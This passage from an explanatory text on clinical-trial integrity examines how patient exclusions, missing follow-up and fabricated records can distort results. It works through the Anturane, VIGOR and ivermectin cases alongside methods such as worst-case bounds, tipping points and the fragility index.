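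Robert Temple, who audited the deaths, gives the counts in *Data Quality* (2018). The trialists had excluded nine patients after they died, eight from the drug group and one from the placebo group. Three had not been taking their pills. The other six were judged ineligible because they had another illness, had entered the trial too late after their heart attack, or failed some other requirement. Restoring all nine brought the count to 51 deaths in the drug group and 63 in the placebo group, and raised the p-value above 0.2. If the exclusions were unrelated to treatment, the chance of at least eight of the nine coming from the drug group would be about 2%.

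Temple writes that the FDA never learned exactly how this happened, or whether the people making the decisions knew which treatment each patient had received. A drug cannot help someone who does not swallow it, but removing patients who had not taken their pills can still bias the results, because these patients evidently differ in other ways that affect survival. Temple cites an earlier trial, the Coronary Drug Project, in which patients who took their pills regularly survived better even when the pills were placebos.

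The trialists left out another 33 deaths because of their timing. These patients had died within seven days of starting treatment, before the drug was expected to work, or more than seven days after stopping it. The trialists had planned at least some of these exclusions in advance. Because 19 of the deaths were on placebo and 14 on the drug, leaving them out made the drug look slightly less effective, although it removed over three times as many deaths as the exclusions for ineligibility and poor compliance.

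The classification of sudden deaths had a related problem, because moving a death into another category lowers the count of sudden deaths just as removing the patient does. One patient on Anturane was found dead 26 days after a second heart attack, and the trialists attributed the death to that heart attack. When a patient on placebo died 20 days after a second heart attack, they classified the death as sudden. The trialists reported 24 early sudden deaths on placebo and 6 on Anturane. After Temple had reviewed about half of all the deaths, the counts were 18 and 11. He knew which group each patient was in, so his count could also be biased, and he concluded only that the original classification was unreliable.

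When all deaths were counted, there were still fewer among patients taking Anturane than among those not taking it (65 against 82, p = 0.162), so the drug may have had some benefit. But the trial was inconclusive, and the exclusions made it look nearly conclusive.

### Three heart attacks missing from VIGOR

The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Its main purpose was to compare damage to the stomach and bowel, but the investigators also monitored heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Five years later, the journal's editors stated in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the article had omitted three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib. The table gives their recalculation. A person-year is one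 patient followed for one year.

| | Without the three | With the three |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks on rofecoxib | 17 in 2,315 person-years | 20 in 2,698 person-years |
| Heart attacks on naproxen | 4 in 2,316 person-years | 4 in 2,699 person-years |
| Relative risk (95% interval) | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Relative risk in patients with no medical reason to take aspirin (95% interval) | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

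Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance and so did not belong in the main analysis. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the investigators, gave the same defense in an interview, Pharm Exec's *thought leader scientific expression*. The investigators had stopped counting heart attacks about a month before they stopped counting stomach and bowel events, and the article did not mention the difference.

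The editors at first assumed that the authors had learned of the three heart attacks too late to include them. Then a memorandum dated 5 July 2000 emerged in a lawsuit. According to Curfman and colleagues, it showed that at least two authors knew about the heart attacks at least two weeks before submitting the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. Eleven of the authors, none of them Merck employees, defended the article in the journal in March 2006, and the editors stood by their criticism.

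Both sides could be right about the dates. If the investigators fixed the cut-off in advance, they did not choose it to remove these three patients, and extending the count only because more heart attacks had occurred would also have been biased. But they should have explained to readers why they followed patients for longer for the drug's expected benefit than for a possible harm. They could have kept their main analysis and added a sentence about the later cases.

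The omission also changed the overall result less than its notoriety suggests. The rate on rofecoxib was 7.3 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years without the three cases and 7.4 with them. The relative risk rose mainly because the naproxen group went another month without a heart attack. The omission mattered more for the article's conclusion that the risk differed between patients who had a medical reason to take aspirin and those who did not, which Curfman and colleagues call misleading.

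### Modified intention-to-treat

Few trials receive this much scrutiny, and in most of them readers have only a label by which to judge the exclusions. Abraha and colleagues studied trials labelled "modified intention-to-treat" and found no consistent definition of the term. It can mean leaving out people who never took a dose, had no follow-up, or proved ineligible. The finding cited earlier, that such trials make treatments look better on average, comes from their 2015 comparison of trials.

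That average does not show how many of the exclusions were decided after the results were known. It would also be unfair to treat the label as a sign of manipulation. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* (Rehman, Ferrand and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence from Abraha's group that most trials exclude some participants after randomisation. Readers need to know when the researchers wrote the exclusion rule and what they knew at the time.

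### Which remedies work

Researchers who fix the exclusion rule before seeing any results can't choose one to suit those results. The rule is useful to outsiders only if it is in a dated public document and specific enough to apply without further judgement. "We will exclude outliers" is too vague because it would permit every rule in the mouse example. A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one, like the rule in the earlier example of frail patients that removed everyone who stopped taking the drug.

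Blinding helps with problems that researchers did not foresee. If a machine breaks or a clinic misreads its instructions, someone who knows neither the patient's group nor the outcome can decide what to do. Blinding would have prevented anyone from deliberately favouring Anturane. It does not help if the evidence for exclusion comes from searching one group more thoroughly than the other, as may have happened in the NordICC screening trial.

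Excluding people after randomisation is most justified when they should never have entered the trial. If a patient in an antibiotic trial turns out not to have the infection, Rehman and colleagues recommend stopping treatment and leaving the patient out of the analysis. Including such patients can make a useful drug look less effective than it is. Excluding them is reasonably safe if the decision depends on facts that were already true before randomisation and the researchers looked for those facts equally hard in both groups.

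Eligibility is often unclear. In BREATHE, a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin for chronic lung disease in 347 young people with HIV, inconsistent height measurements had affected the lung function calculations, and corrected figures put 11 participants outside the limit for entry. The investigators first proposed withdrawing them, but the trial's oversight committees advised keeping them. Lung function varies during the day, so a test a few hours later might have given a different answer, and doctors would make similar errors when prescribing the drug. The investigators made the decision before analysing the data and planned analyses both with and without the 11. The choice made no practical difference. Azithromycin did not improve lung function in either analysis, and the difference between the groups was 0.06 standardised units with the 11 included (95% interval −0.10 to 0.21) and 0.07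 without them (−0.08 to 0.23).

Simmons and colleagues would require all authors who remove observations to also report the result with those observations included. They doubt that publishing the raw data is an adequate substitute, because few readers would reanalyse the data, and a journal that lets authors omit a whole group from an article would presumably let them omit it from the data file too. Their requirement takes little work to meet, but it depends on authors admitting that they removed something.

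When several decisions are debatable, researchers can run the analysis under every reasonable combination of them. Steegen and colleagues named this a multiverse analysis in 2016. The Anturane trial involved two main decisions of this kind, which give four analyses. The third p-value below is approximate and comes from a simple comparison of two equal groups. The other three are the FDA's.

| Patients removed as ineligible or non-compliant | Deaths outside the time limits | Deaths on drug | Deaths on placebo | p-value |
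|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | 43 | 62 | 0.058 |
| Included | Left out | 51 | 63 | Above 0.2 |
| Left out | Included | 57 | 80 | About 0.04 |
| Included | Included | 65 | 82 | 0.162 |

The table shows that the evidence for the drug depends on removing the ineligible and non-compliant patients, whatever one decides about timing. It does not show which of the four analyses is correct, and counting how many are significant would be a mistake because the reasons for removing patients were poor. A multiverse analysis can also give false reassurance if every exclusion rule it includes removes people who stopped treatment, since all the results may then agree and share the same bias.

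## Calculating how far the missing cases could move a result

In the made-up trial of a useless heart drug, the published result was 30 heart attacks among 480 treated patients and 50 among 500 controls. Suppose a reader learns from the report that 20 treated patients are missing from the analysis, but not what happened to them. The reader can't know that all 20 had heart attacks, but can still calculate every result these patients could have produced.

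### Worst-case bounds

If a group has e events among the n patients analysed, and m patients are missing, the risk for the whole group is between e/(n + m), if none of the missing patients had an event, and (e + m)/(n + m), if they all did. For the treated group these are 30/500 (6%) and 50/500 (10%). The control group has nobody missing and a risk of 10%, so the drug reduced the risk by between 0 and 4 percentage points, and the true reduction is at one end of that range.

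Economists and statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds, and the economist Charles Manski did much to develop them. They hold whatever the reason for the missing data, but they are often wide. For a single group, the distance between the limits is the share of patients missing, m/(n + m). For the difference between two groups, it is the sum of their missing shares. If a trial lost 10% of each group, the range for the difference in risk would be 20 percentage points wide, a larger difference than most treatments could achieve. Enrolling more patients narrows the confidence interval but not the bounds, unless a smaller share goes missing. In the knee trial that analysed 100 of its 379 patients, the range for the overall risk of any yes-or-no outcome would be 74 points wide.

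The bounds are more useful for COVID STEROID 2, which compared two doses of dexamethasone. On the higher dose, 157 of 490 patients died (32.0%), compared with 180 of 478 on the lower dose (37.7%). Seven patients were missing from each group. If the missing patients on the higher dose all died and those on the lower dose all survived, the risks would be 33.0% and 37.1%. In the opposite case they would be 31.6% and 38.6%, so the difference lies between 4.1 and 7.0 percentage points. Another 18 people were randomised but are not in the intention-to-treat population. A reader who does not know their groups can add all 18 to the first case as deaths on the higher dose. The risks would then be 35.3% and 37.1%, so the missing patients could not have reversed the direction of the result.

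The bounds cover only the missing outcomes, so chance could still have produced the result. In the heart drug example, the bounds ran from no reduction to a reduction of 4 points. Adding the usual 95% margin of error at each end widens that range to anything from a 7.4-point reduction to a 3.7-point increase.

### The tipping point

A tipping-point analysis calculates how bad the missing outcomes would have to be to overturn a study's conclusion. The table shows the results of adding the 20 missing patients back to the treated group with different assumed outcomes and repeating the same simple test of two proportions each time.

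| Heart attacks among the 20 missing | Treated risk | Reduction in risk (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 4.0 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 6.2% | 3.8 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 3.6 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 3.4 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 8.0% | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 10.0% | 0 | 1.00 |

The result stops being significant if at least three of the 20 missing patients had heart attacks. Three would be a risk of 15%, or 2.4 times the 6.25% among the treated patients who were analysed. Whether a risk that high is believable is a medical question, but it is much easier to discuss than whether the missing data could matter. Chance alone might produce three or more heart attacks. The probability is about 13% if the missing patients had the same 6.25% risk, and about 32% if they had the control group's 10% risk.

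A tipping point depends on the test and the conclusion. With a continuity correction, a common adjustment that makes this test more cautious, the tipping point is two heart attacks. A doctor who would prescribe the drug only if it prevented at least three heart attacks per 100 patients might ignore the p-value, and for that doctor the tipping point is six. If both groups have missing patients, no single number is enough, and the researchers need to show a grid of possible outcomes for the two groups.

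### Outcomes without limits and undisclosed numbers

Worst-case bounds work for heart attacks because a patient either had one or did not. For an average, the reader has to replace each missing value with the lowest possible value and then the highest. This is feasible for a pain score from 0 to 100, although with 10% of the scores missing, the possible range for a group's average is already 10 points wide. It fails for hospital costs because they have no upper limit, so a single missing patient's bill could raise the average to any level. Researchers can impose a limit, such as the highest bill they observed, but the result then depends on the limit they chose.

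The median (the middle value) is easier to handle because an extreme bill affects it no more than a moderately high one does. If 10% of the patients are missing, the median for the whole group must lie between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the observed values, but papers rarely print those percentiles.

Bounds are also uninformative if the report does not disclose how many cases are missing. As m grows, e/(n + m) approaches zero and (e + m)/(n + m) approaches one, so if m is unknown, the only limits are 0% and 100%. Sometimes the number randomised appears elsewhere, such as in a trial registry, and the reader can subtract the number reported to find m. Otherwise the best option is to calculate how many undisclosed cases would overturn the result. In the heart drug trial, two unreported treated patients with heart attacks would be enough (p = 0.057). This is fewer than in the table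 because no event-free missing patients offset them.

### Assuming a ratio of risks

Most researchers find worst-case bounds too wide and add an assumption to narrow them. For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest assumption is that the missing patients' risk was some multiple, y, of the followed patients' risk. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis* (Akl, Johnston and colleagues, 2013) explains how to do the calculation from published totals alone. If e of the n followed patients had events, the m missing patients add m × y × e/n events. In the heart drug trial, that is 20 × y × 30/480, or 1.25y. A ratio of 2 adds 2.5 events and leaves the result significant (p = 0.044), while a ratio of 3 adds 3.75 and does not (p = 0.064).

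Akl and colleagues (2013) advise against using a ratio of 1, even though it may look neutral. It leaves the estimated risk unchanged but counts assumed outcomes as observed ones, which makes the result look more precise than it is. In the example, the p-value falls slightly, from 0.032 to 0.030, although no data have been added. This criticism also applies, less strongly, to every other fixed ratio, because the calculation still treats assumed events as observed.

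Some trials assume an outcome for lost patients without giving that assumption much attention. EXCEL compared stents with bypass surgery for disease of the left main coronary artery. In one analysis, the investigators counted every lost patient as having had no death, stroke or heart attack. This made surgery look better than it should because more patients were lost from the surgery group, as Baer, Fremes and colleagues (2021) point out in *On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up*. The investigators also tested other assumptions. Trials of ways to stop smoking usually assume the bad outcome instead, counting everyone lost as still smoking. This is often reasonable but can mislead if one group loses more people.

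### How many published trials would lose significance

The largest application of these assumptions is LOST-IT, which Akl, Briel and colleagues (2012) report in *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up*. They collected 235 trials published in five leading medical journals between 2005 and 2007, each with a statistically significant result on a yes-or-no outcome that matters to patients. The reports of 31 trials (13%) did not disclose whether anyone was lost to follow-up, so readers could not calculate any of the bounds. Another 191 trials reported some loss. Although the median loss in these was only 6% of participants, the median trial lost about one patient for every four who had the event.

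Akl and colleagues (2012) then recalculated 160 of these trials. They left out trials whose results were no longer significant in a simple analysis of the observed patients, because missing patients could not explain that change. They recoded every outcome so that an event was always a bad outcome.

| Assumption about the missing patients | Trials that lose significance |
|---|---|
| None in the treatment group had the event, all in the control group did | 0% |
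| None in either group had the event | 9% |
| All in both groups had the event | 17% |
| All in the treatment group had the event, none in the control group did | 58% |
| 1.5 times the observed risk in the treatment group, the same risk in the control group | 7% |
| 2 times in the treatment group, the same in the control group | 15% |
| 3 times in the treatment group, the same in the control group | 26% |
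| 5 times in the treatment group, the same in the control group | 33% |
| 5 times in both groups | Less than 1% |

(The 9% comes from the results section. The abstract gives 19% for the same assumption, which is probably a misprint.)

The last two rows differ only in the control group. As with the odds ratio earlier, missing patients can be much sicker than the rest without affecting most conclusions, if this is equally true in both groups.

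The claim that up to a third of trials would lose significance therefore depends on a strong assumption with weak evidence behind it. The ratio of 5 comes from African HIV treatment programmes, where researchers traced patients who had stopped attending and found that they had died at five times the rate of those who stayed. These patients may have little in common with people who drop out of a trial in a rich country. On the other hand, the calculation could understate the problem, because it ignores the uncertainty in the assumed events and because many less prominent journals probably publish trials with heavier losses.

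Results from later cardiology trials were less sensitive to missing patients. Fong, Ford and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials*, applied the same method to 117 trials with statistically significant results from 2014 to 2018, in which the median loss was only 2%. If missing treated patients had three times the risk of those who were followed, and missing controls had no added risk, 16% of the trials would lose significance, compared with 26% in LOST-IT. But none of the trials compared the baseline characteristics of the lost patients with those of the others, so readers had little evidence for choosing one risk ratio over another.

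### Multiple imputation with a shift

Researchers who hold the individual-level data can do better than a fixed ratio. In multiple imputation, they use the patients with complete records to build a model that predicts the missing outcomes from facts such as age, severity of disease and earlier measurements. They fill in each missing value many times, with random variation, to create perhaps 50 complete data sets, then analyse each one and average the results. The variance of the final estimate is the average variance within the data sets, plus the variance between them multiplied by (1 + 1/M), where M is the number of data sets. This avoids false precision, because when the model predicts the missing outcomes less well, the results vary more between data sets and the interval widens.

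Ordinary multiple imputation assumes that the data are missing at random, in the sense explained earlier. To drop that assumption, researchers add a shift to the imputed values, usually only in the treated group. They might suppose that missing patients were 5 points worse on a pain scale than similar patients who stayed, then 10 points worse, and so on until they reach the tipping point, the shift at which the conclusion changes.

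Readers can get a rough version of this from published totals. Suppose a painkiller reduces pain by 6 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10, and 20% of the treated patients are missing. For every point of extra pain the missing patients had compared with the other treated patients, the benefit shrinks by 0.2 points. A difference of 10 points therefore reduces the benefit by 2 points and brings the lower end of the interval to zero, if the width of the interval stays about the same. A difference of 30 points eliminates the benefit. This calculation works just as well for outcomes with no maximum, such as hospital costs, because it relies instead on a judgement about how different the missing patients could plausibly be.

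### Lee's trimming bounds

Trimming bounds require no guess about how different the missing people were. Lee (2008) developed them in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study whether Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young Americans, raised hourly wages. The US Department of Labor had evaluated the programme in a randomised experiment, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme itself affected who had a job. Four years after assignment, more than 40% of the people in the study were not working.

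Lee's method removes the surplus from the group with the larger share of observed outcomes. If 84% of one group and 80% of the other have outcomes, the surplus is (84 − 80)/84, or about 4.8% of the people observed in the first group. Nobody can identify these people, so the researcher removes the highest 4.8% of that group's values and calculates the effect, then puts them back and does the same with the lowest 4.8%. The two results are the bounds. They apply only to people whose outcome would have been observed in either group, a principal stratum of the kind described earlier.

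Lee's bounds can be far narrower than worst-case bounds. If each of those groups had 500 people and a yes-or-no outcome, the worst-case range for the difference would be 36 percentage points wide, while Lee's would be 5. For the effect of Job Corps on wages after four years, the worst-case bounds ran from roughly −75% to +80%, even after Lee had capped the most extreme wages. His trimming method gave a range of −3.7% to +11.2%, which also allows for chance.

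This gain depends on an assumption called monotonicity, which means that treatment cannot cause some people to be observed and others to go missing. Job Corps may move some people into work, but it must not also move others out of it. Lee notes that this could fail if career advice persuades some participants to return to education. In a drug trial, it could fail if some patients leave because of side effects while others stay because the drug relieves their pain.

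If monotonicity fails, the bounds can be badly wrong. When both groups lose the same share of patients, there is no surplus to trim, so the method treats the observed difference as unbiased. But in the earlier example, the researchers made a useless heart drug look effective by removing 20 patients from each group. The data cannot prove that monotonicity holds, although comparing the observed patients' characteristics across the groups may show that it fails. *Generalizing trimming bounds for endogenously missing outcome data using random forests* describes a way to use such characteristics to narrow the bounds and relax the assumption.

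For a yes-or-no outcome, readers can trim the published counts themselves, but for wages they would need the individual values. Trimming also barely narrows the worst-case range when one group is complete. In the original heart drug example, trimming removes 20 of the 500 controls and gives a reduction in risk of between 0 and 4.2 points.

### The fragility index

Many medical papers use a cruder measure called the fragility index, which is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change, from event to non-event or the reverse, for a significant result to stop being significant. In the heart drug trial the index is 2 by the same simple test, because counting two of the 450 treated patients who had no heart attack as having had one raises the p-value to 0.06.

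Researchers often compare this index with the number of patients lost. *The fragility index*, a review of 123 trials in head and neck cancer, found a median index of 2. In 71 of the trials (57.7%), the index was no larger than the number of patients lost. *The statistical fragility of the management options for reverse shoulder arthroplasty* found that 13 of 19 trials of shoulder replacement lost more patients than the median index. These figures suggest that the lost patients' outcomes could have overturned most of these results.

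The comparison is unsound because the index changes the outcomes of patients already in the analysis, whereas restoring a lost patient adds someone new. *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?* (Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial in which treatment succeeded for 40 of 50 patients in one group and 26 of 50 in the other. The trial's index is 4. But adding four lost patients, split evenly between the groups and given the outcomes that most weaken the result, raises the p-value only from 0.006 to 0.023. With an even split, it takes eight lost patients to make the result non-significant. That split is a favourable assumption, and seven would be enough if they all came from the more successful group.

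How misleading the comparison is depends on how common the event is. Changing one patient's outcome in a group of n changes the group's risk by 1/n. Adding a lost patient who had the event changes it by about (1 − r)/n, where r is the risk already observed in that group. When events are rare in the treated group, as in the heart drug trial, the two changes are nearly equal. But adding a control patient without the event changes the control group's risk by only about r/n, which is almost nothing if events are equally rare there. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, a review of 84 fragility studies, acknowledges that the comparison assumes every lost patient was in the treatment group and had the worst outcome, but recommends it as a practical use of the index.

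The cancer figures have another weakness. In 42 of the 123 trials, the index was 0 because the result was not significant on the reviewers' test to begin with. Zero is never larger than the number of patients lost, so the 71 automatically include all 42 of these trials. Of the other 81 trials, only 29 had an index no larger than the number lost.

Baer and colleagues propose an index that changes only the lost patients' outcomes. They predict these outcomes from the observed patients, allow the lost patients' risk to differ somewhat, and count how many predictions would have to be wrong to reverse the result. They also exclude combinations of outcomes that are too unlikely. One of their examples is GOPCABE, which compared two methods of bypass surgery in elderly patients and found no significant difference. There were 154 events among 1,179 patients in one group and 167 among 1,191 in the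 other, and another 33 patients were lost or withdrew. No set of outcomes for those 33 could have made the difference significant. For a single trial, though, a table like the one for the heart drug gives readers much the same information and shows every step.

### Whether worst cases are too pessimistic

People usually object to worst-case bounds because they find the worst case implausible. Akl and colleagues (2012) themselves call it "extreme and generally unrealistic". For it to be true in the heart drug trial, the missing patients must have had 16 times the risk of the other treated patients.

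Sometimes the worst case is close to absurd. Akl and colleagues (2013) examined a review of factor Xa inhibitors, drugs that prevent blood clots after hip or knee replacement. Fewer than 1% of the observed patients had a clot with symptoms, but between 3% and 41% of the patients in each trial had no data, mostly because they had not had a scan. A worst-case calculation would assume that every missing patient on these drugs had a clot. More realistic assumptions made little difference. The odds ratio was 0.46 in the main analysis, and 0.59 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.87) if missing patients on these drugs had three times the observed risk. It would be a mistake to reject this evidence because it fails the worst-case calculation.

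The bounds are still worth calculating because they separate what the data establish from what the researchers assume. If a result holds even in the worst case, it doesn't depend on assumptions about the missing patients' outcomes. Otherwise, someone has to defend a narrower assumption about those outcomes, and the tipping point shows how strong that assumption has to be.

The objection is also much weaker for excluded patients than for those lost to follow-up. Patients who move house or tire of questionnaires probably did not all have heart attacks, but researchers may already know the outcomes of the patients they exclude. All nine patients whom the Anturane investigators removed as ineligible or non-compliant had died, and an assumed ratio of 2 or 3 would have greatly underestimated the deaths among them. When researchers know these outcomes and do not report them, readers have good reason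 to use the worst case, since the researchers could easily replace it with the real number.

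## What individual records reveal, and what can be checked without them

The calculations in the previous section take the published counts as true. If a report gives 30 heart attacks among 480 treated patients, readers can work out how another 20 patients could have changed the result, but they cannot tell whether the 480 existed. Checking that usually means looking at the individual records. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, spent three years doing this with trials submitted for publication.

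### False data in trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle had a spreadsheet of individual records for 153 of them and only summary data for the rest. He counted data as false if the authors had copied tables or figures from published work, repeated blocks of values within a spreadsheet, reported impossible values or got their calculations wrong, so "false" covers incompetence as well as fraud. He called a trial a "zombie" if the false data were bad enough that he would have expected a journal to retract it.

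| | With individual records | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged "zombie" | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Individual records offer many more places for a pattern to show. A typical manuscript summarised five characteristics of the patients before treatment, while a typical spreadsheet had 89 rows and 49 columns. Carlisle coloured the cells by value, plotted each column in the order supplied, and counted the final digits. He spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns, and found its copied blocks only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. By then the journal had published the trial, after five revisions that Carlisle himself had edited.

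The 44% does not apply to trials in general, because the journal requested records selectively. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for them only if something made him suspicious, such as copied text, an author with a history of false data, or groups that were unusually alike or unlike at the start. He obtained records for 16 of 314 trials this way. The journal then began routinely requesting records from seven countries that submitted many trials (China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey), and Carlisle obtained them for 137 of the next 212 trials. Of these 137, he judged 34 of the 108 from those seven countries to be zombies, but only one of the 29 from elsewhere.

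The figures establish only a wide range for how many of the 526 trials had false data. By Carlisle's definition, at least 73 (14%) did. In the worst case, where every trial without individual records also had false data, the total would be 440 (84%).

The selection also exaggerates the contrast between 44% and 2%, since suspicious trials were more likely to be in the first column. It is fairer to compare all the trials from mainland China before and after the change of policy. Carlisle found false data in 4 of 47 before and 23 of 49 after. Chinese researchers are very unlikely to have become five times as likely to submit false data within a year or so, so the main explanation is probably access to individual records. Carlisle might also have grown more suspicious of Chinese trials, as he acknowledges.

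In *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) points out that nobody independently repeated Carlisle's classification of the trials, so readers do not know how often a second editor would have agreed with it. He thinks the rates for the 153 trials are more likely too low than too high, because Carlisle could catch only clumsy manipulation. Carlisle sometimes found false data only on a second or third look.

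Ioannidis calls the 153 trials a biased sample but still extrapolates from them. He multiplies each country's rate of false data by its number of registered trials and arrives at almost 90,000 false trials from the seven countries. Nearly a quarter of these are Iranian, because he applies a rate of 75% to Iran's 27,064 registered trials. That rate comes from a sample of four trials, three of which had false data, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The "hundreds of thousands" in his title also depends on a guess about the number of unregistered trials.

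Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, including 15 zombies. Three of the 24 appeared in *Anaesthesia* itself, two of them with what he considered minor, honest errors, which the authors corrected. Confidentiality prevents an editor who rejects a trial from warning other journals, so readers may come across the trial elsewhere with no sign that anyone had found a problem.

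### The ivermectin spreadsheet

In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar and five colleagues posted a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, on treating covid-19 with ivermectin, a standard drug for parasitic worms. They reported a trial with 600 participants in six groups of 100, in which the drug appeared to cut deaths by more than 90%. Their third version, posted in December, linked to the data. The file was behind a paywall and a password, but Jack Lawrence, who wrote *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* for Grftr News, paid for an account and guessed the password, 1234.

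The file did not match the paper:

| | Preprint | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, mild or moderate illness, standard care | 4 | 0 |
| Deaths, severe illness, ivermectin | 2 | 4 |
| Mean age, mild or moderate illness, ivermectin | 56.7 | 47.5 |
| Asthma, severe illness, standard care | 12% | 0% |
| Earliest date of entry | 8 June 2020 | 12 May 2020 |

A mismatch could mean that the authors had shared the wrong file, but the rows themselves were harder to explain. Brown (2021), in *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin*, found 19 patients in one control group who were nearly identical to 19 others in the same group, often with initials that differed by one letter. In the control group with severe illness, about 60 of the 100 rows appeared to be copies of some 32 others, including a misspelling of "cough" as "coguh". Small differences between the copies made accidental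 duplication unlikely. Of the 600 participants, 410 had even-numbered ages, about nine standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

According to Grftr News, apparent duplicates made up around half of the recorded deaths. Four men aged 51, with nearly the same initials and the same haemoglobin level, were all diagnosed on 22 May and died on 29 May. The copied rows that Brown identified were all in control groups, where every duplicated death would make ivermectin look better compared with standard care. No summary of the trial could have revealed the duplicates, because a total of 20 deaths looks the same whether it counts 20 people once or ten people twice.

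Brown concluded that someone had probably manipulated the file extensively by hand, and that the authors could not have calculated most of their published results from it. He asked them to release the file from the statistical program they claimed to have used. They had not replied to Grftr News by the time it published. The company hosting the preprint withdrew it in July 2021.

By then the trial had affected several meta-analyses, including one by Andrew Hill, a clinical researcher. Paul Sax edited the journal that published Hill's meta-analysis. In NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022), he recalls that Hill had been in direct contact with the researchers behind the largest trial, who had repeatedly assured him their data were sound. Hill offered to retract his paper and then published a new analysis. The table shows his estimates of the risk of death on ivermectin relative to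 the risk without it.

| Trials in the analysis | Relative risk of death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As first presented, about January 2021 | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.35 |
| As first published, 2021 | 0.44 | |
| New analysis, without Elgazzar | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.99 |
| Also without trials at high risk of bias | 0.90 | 0.57 to 1.42 |
| Also without trials with some risk of bias | 0.96 | 0.56 to 1.66 |

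*Ivermectin for COVID-19* (Hill and colleagues, 2022) reports a relative risk of 0.08 for the Elgazzar trial. Leaving that trial out did not eliminate the apparent benefit. Most of the remaining benefit disappeared when Hill and colleagues also left out trials with a high risk of bias, which reviewers can often recognise from the published methods.

Supporters of ivermectin disputed how much the Elgazzar trial mattered. A team led by the doctor Pierre Kory, which had written another favourable review, repeated its analysis without the trial and reported that the results had barely changed. O'Mathúna (2022), in *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, found that the team had also added three new studies and removed another without declaring it, so readers could not tell how leaving out Elgazzar had affected the results. A later meta-analysis of 40 randomised trials,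 *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, found no significant effect on deaths after excluding trials at high risk of bias (relative risk 0.93, 0.74 to 1.18).

### Whether reviews should accept trials without records

Lawrence, Brown and three colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that meta-analyses of summary data alone are inherently unreliable. They proposed that anyone pooling covid-19 trials should request and inspect the individual records from every trial. They also proposed that reviewers should rate a trial as at high risk of bias, or leave it out, if its authors could not or would not supply the records.

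A reply in the same journal, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), defended the usual practice. There is evidence that published figures are often good enough. In *Comparison of aggregate and individual participant data approaches to meta-analysis* (2020), Tierney, Fisher and colleagues used published figures to repeat 18 cancer reviews that had collected individual records. On average, the published figures made the new treatments look slightly better than the records did. The two agreed best when the published figures covered many patients and deaths, though they could differ considerably for a single trial.

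That comparison covers only trials whose researchers handed over their records, and it shows that summaries of such trials are usually accurate. It cannot settle the argument, because Lawrence and colleagues were worried about trials whose records nobody had seen. In those trials, the summary could match the records even if the patients were invented.

A stronger objection is that the proposal would exclude many honest trials. Records disappear, researchers retire, and some consent forms do not allow sharing. *Exploring changes over time and characteristics associated with data retrieval* cites earlier surveys in which about a quarter of the meta-analyses that sought individual records obtained them for less than 80% of eligible participants. Trials with records may differ from the rest, so excluding the rest can bias the pooled result. The proposal would also delay reviews, which matters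 in a pandemic. Carlisle, who had years of practice, told Ioannidis that he needed about three hours per spreadsheet.

The Elgazzar case supports part of the proposal more strongly than the whole. The authors had grudgingly linked to their records more than six months before anyone publicly reported a problem, and in that time other researchers cited the preprint about 30 times. The trial might have met a rule that only required shareable data, because someone had to open the file to find the problem.

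Reviewers can also run the analysis with and without the trials that lack individual records, to see how much the result depends on them. Carlisle suggests a stricter test, in which reviewers repeatedly remove a third of the trials at random, or give the more doubtful ones a higher chance of removal, and see whether the conclusion still holds. Either test would have shown how much the early ivermectin estimates depended on one trial, without anyone having to prove fraud.

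### Reanalysis when the patients are real

Genuine records can also lead to a different conclusion from the published one. Nobody suggested that patients had been invented in Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) sold the drug. Patients received paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001, Martin Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated.

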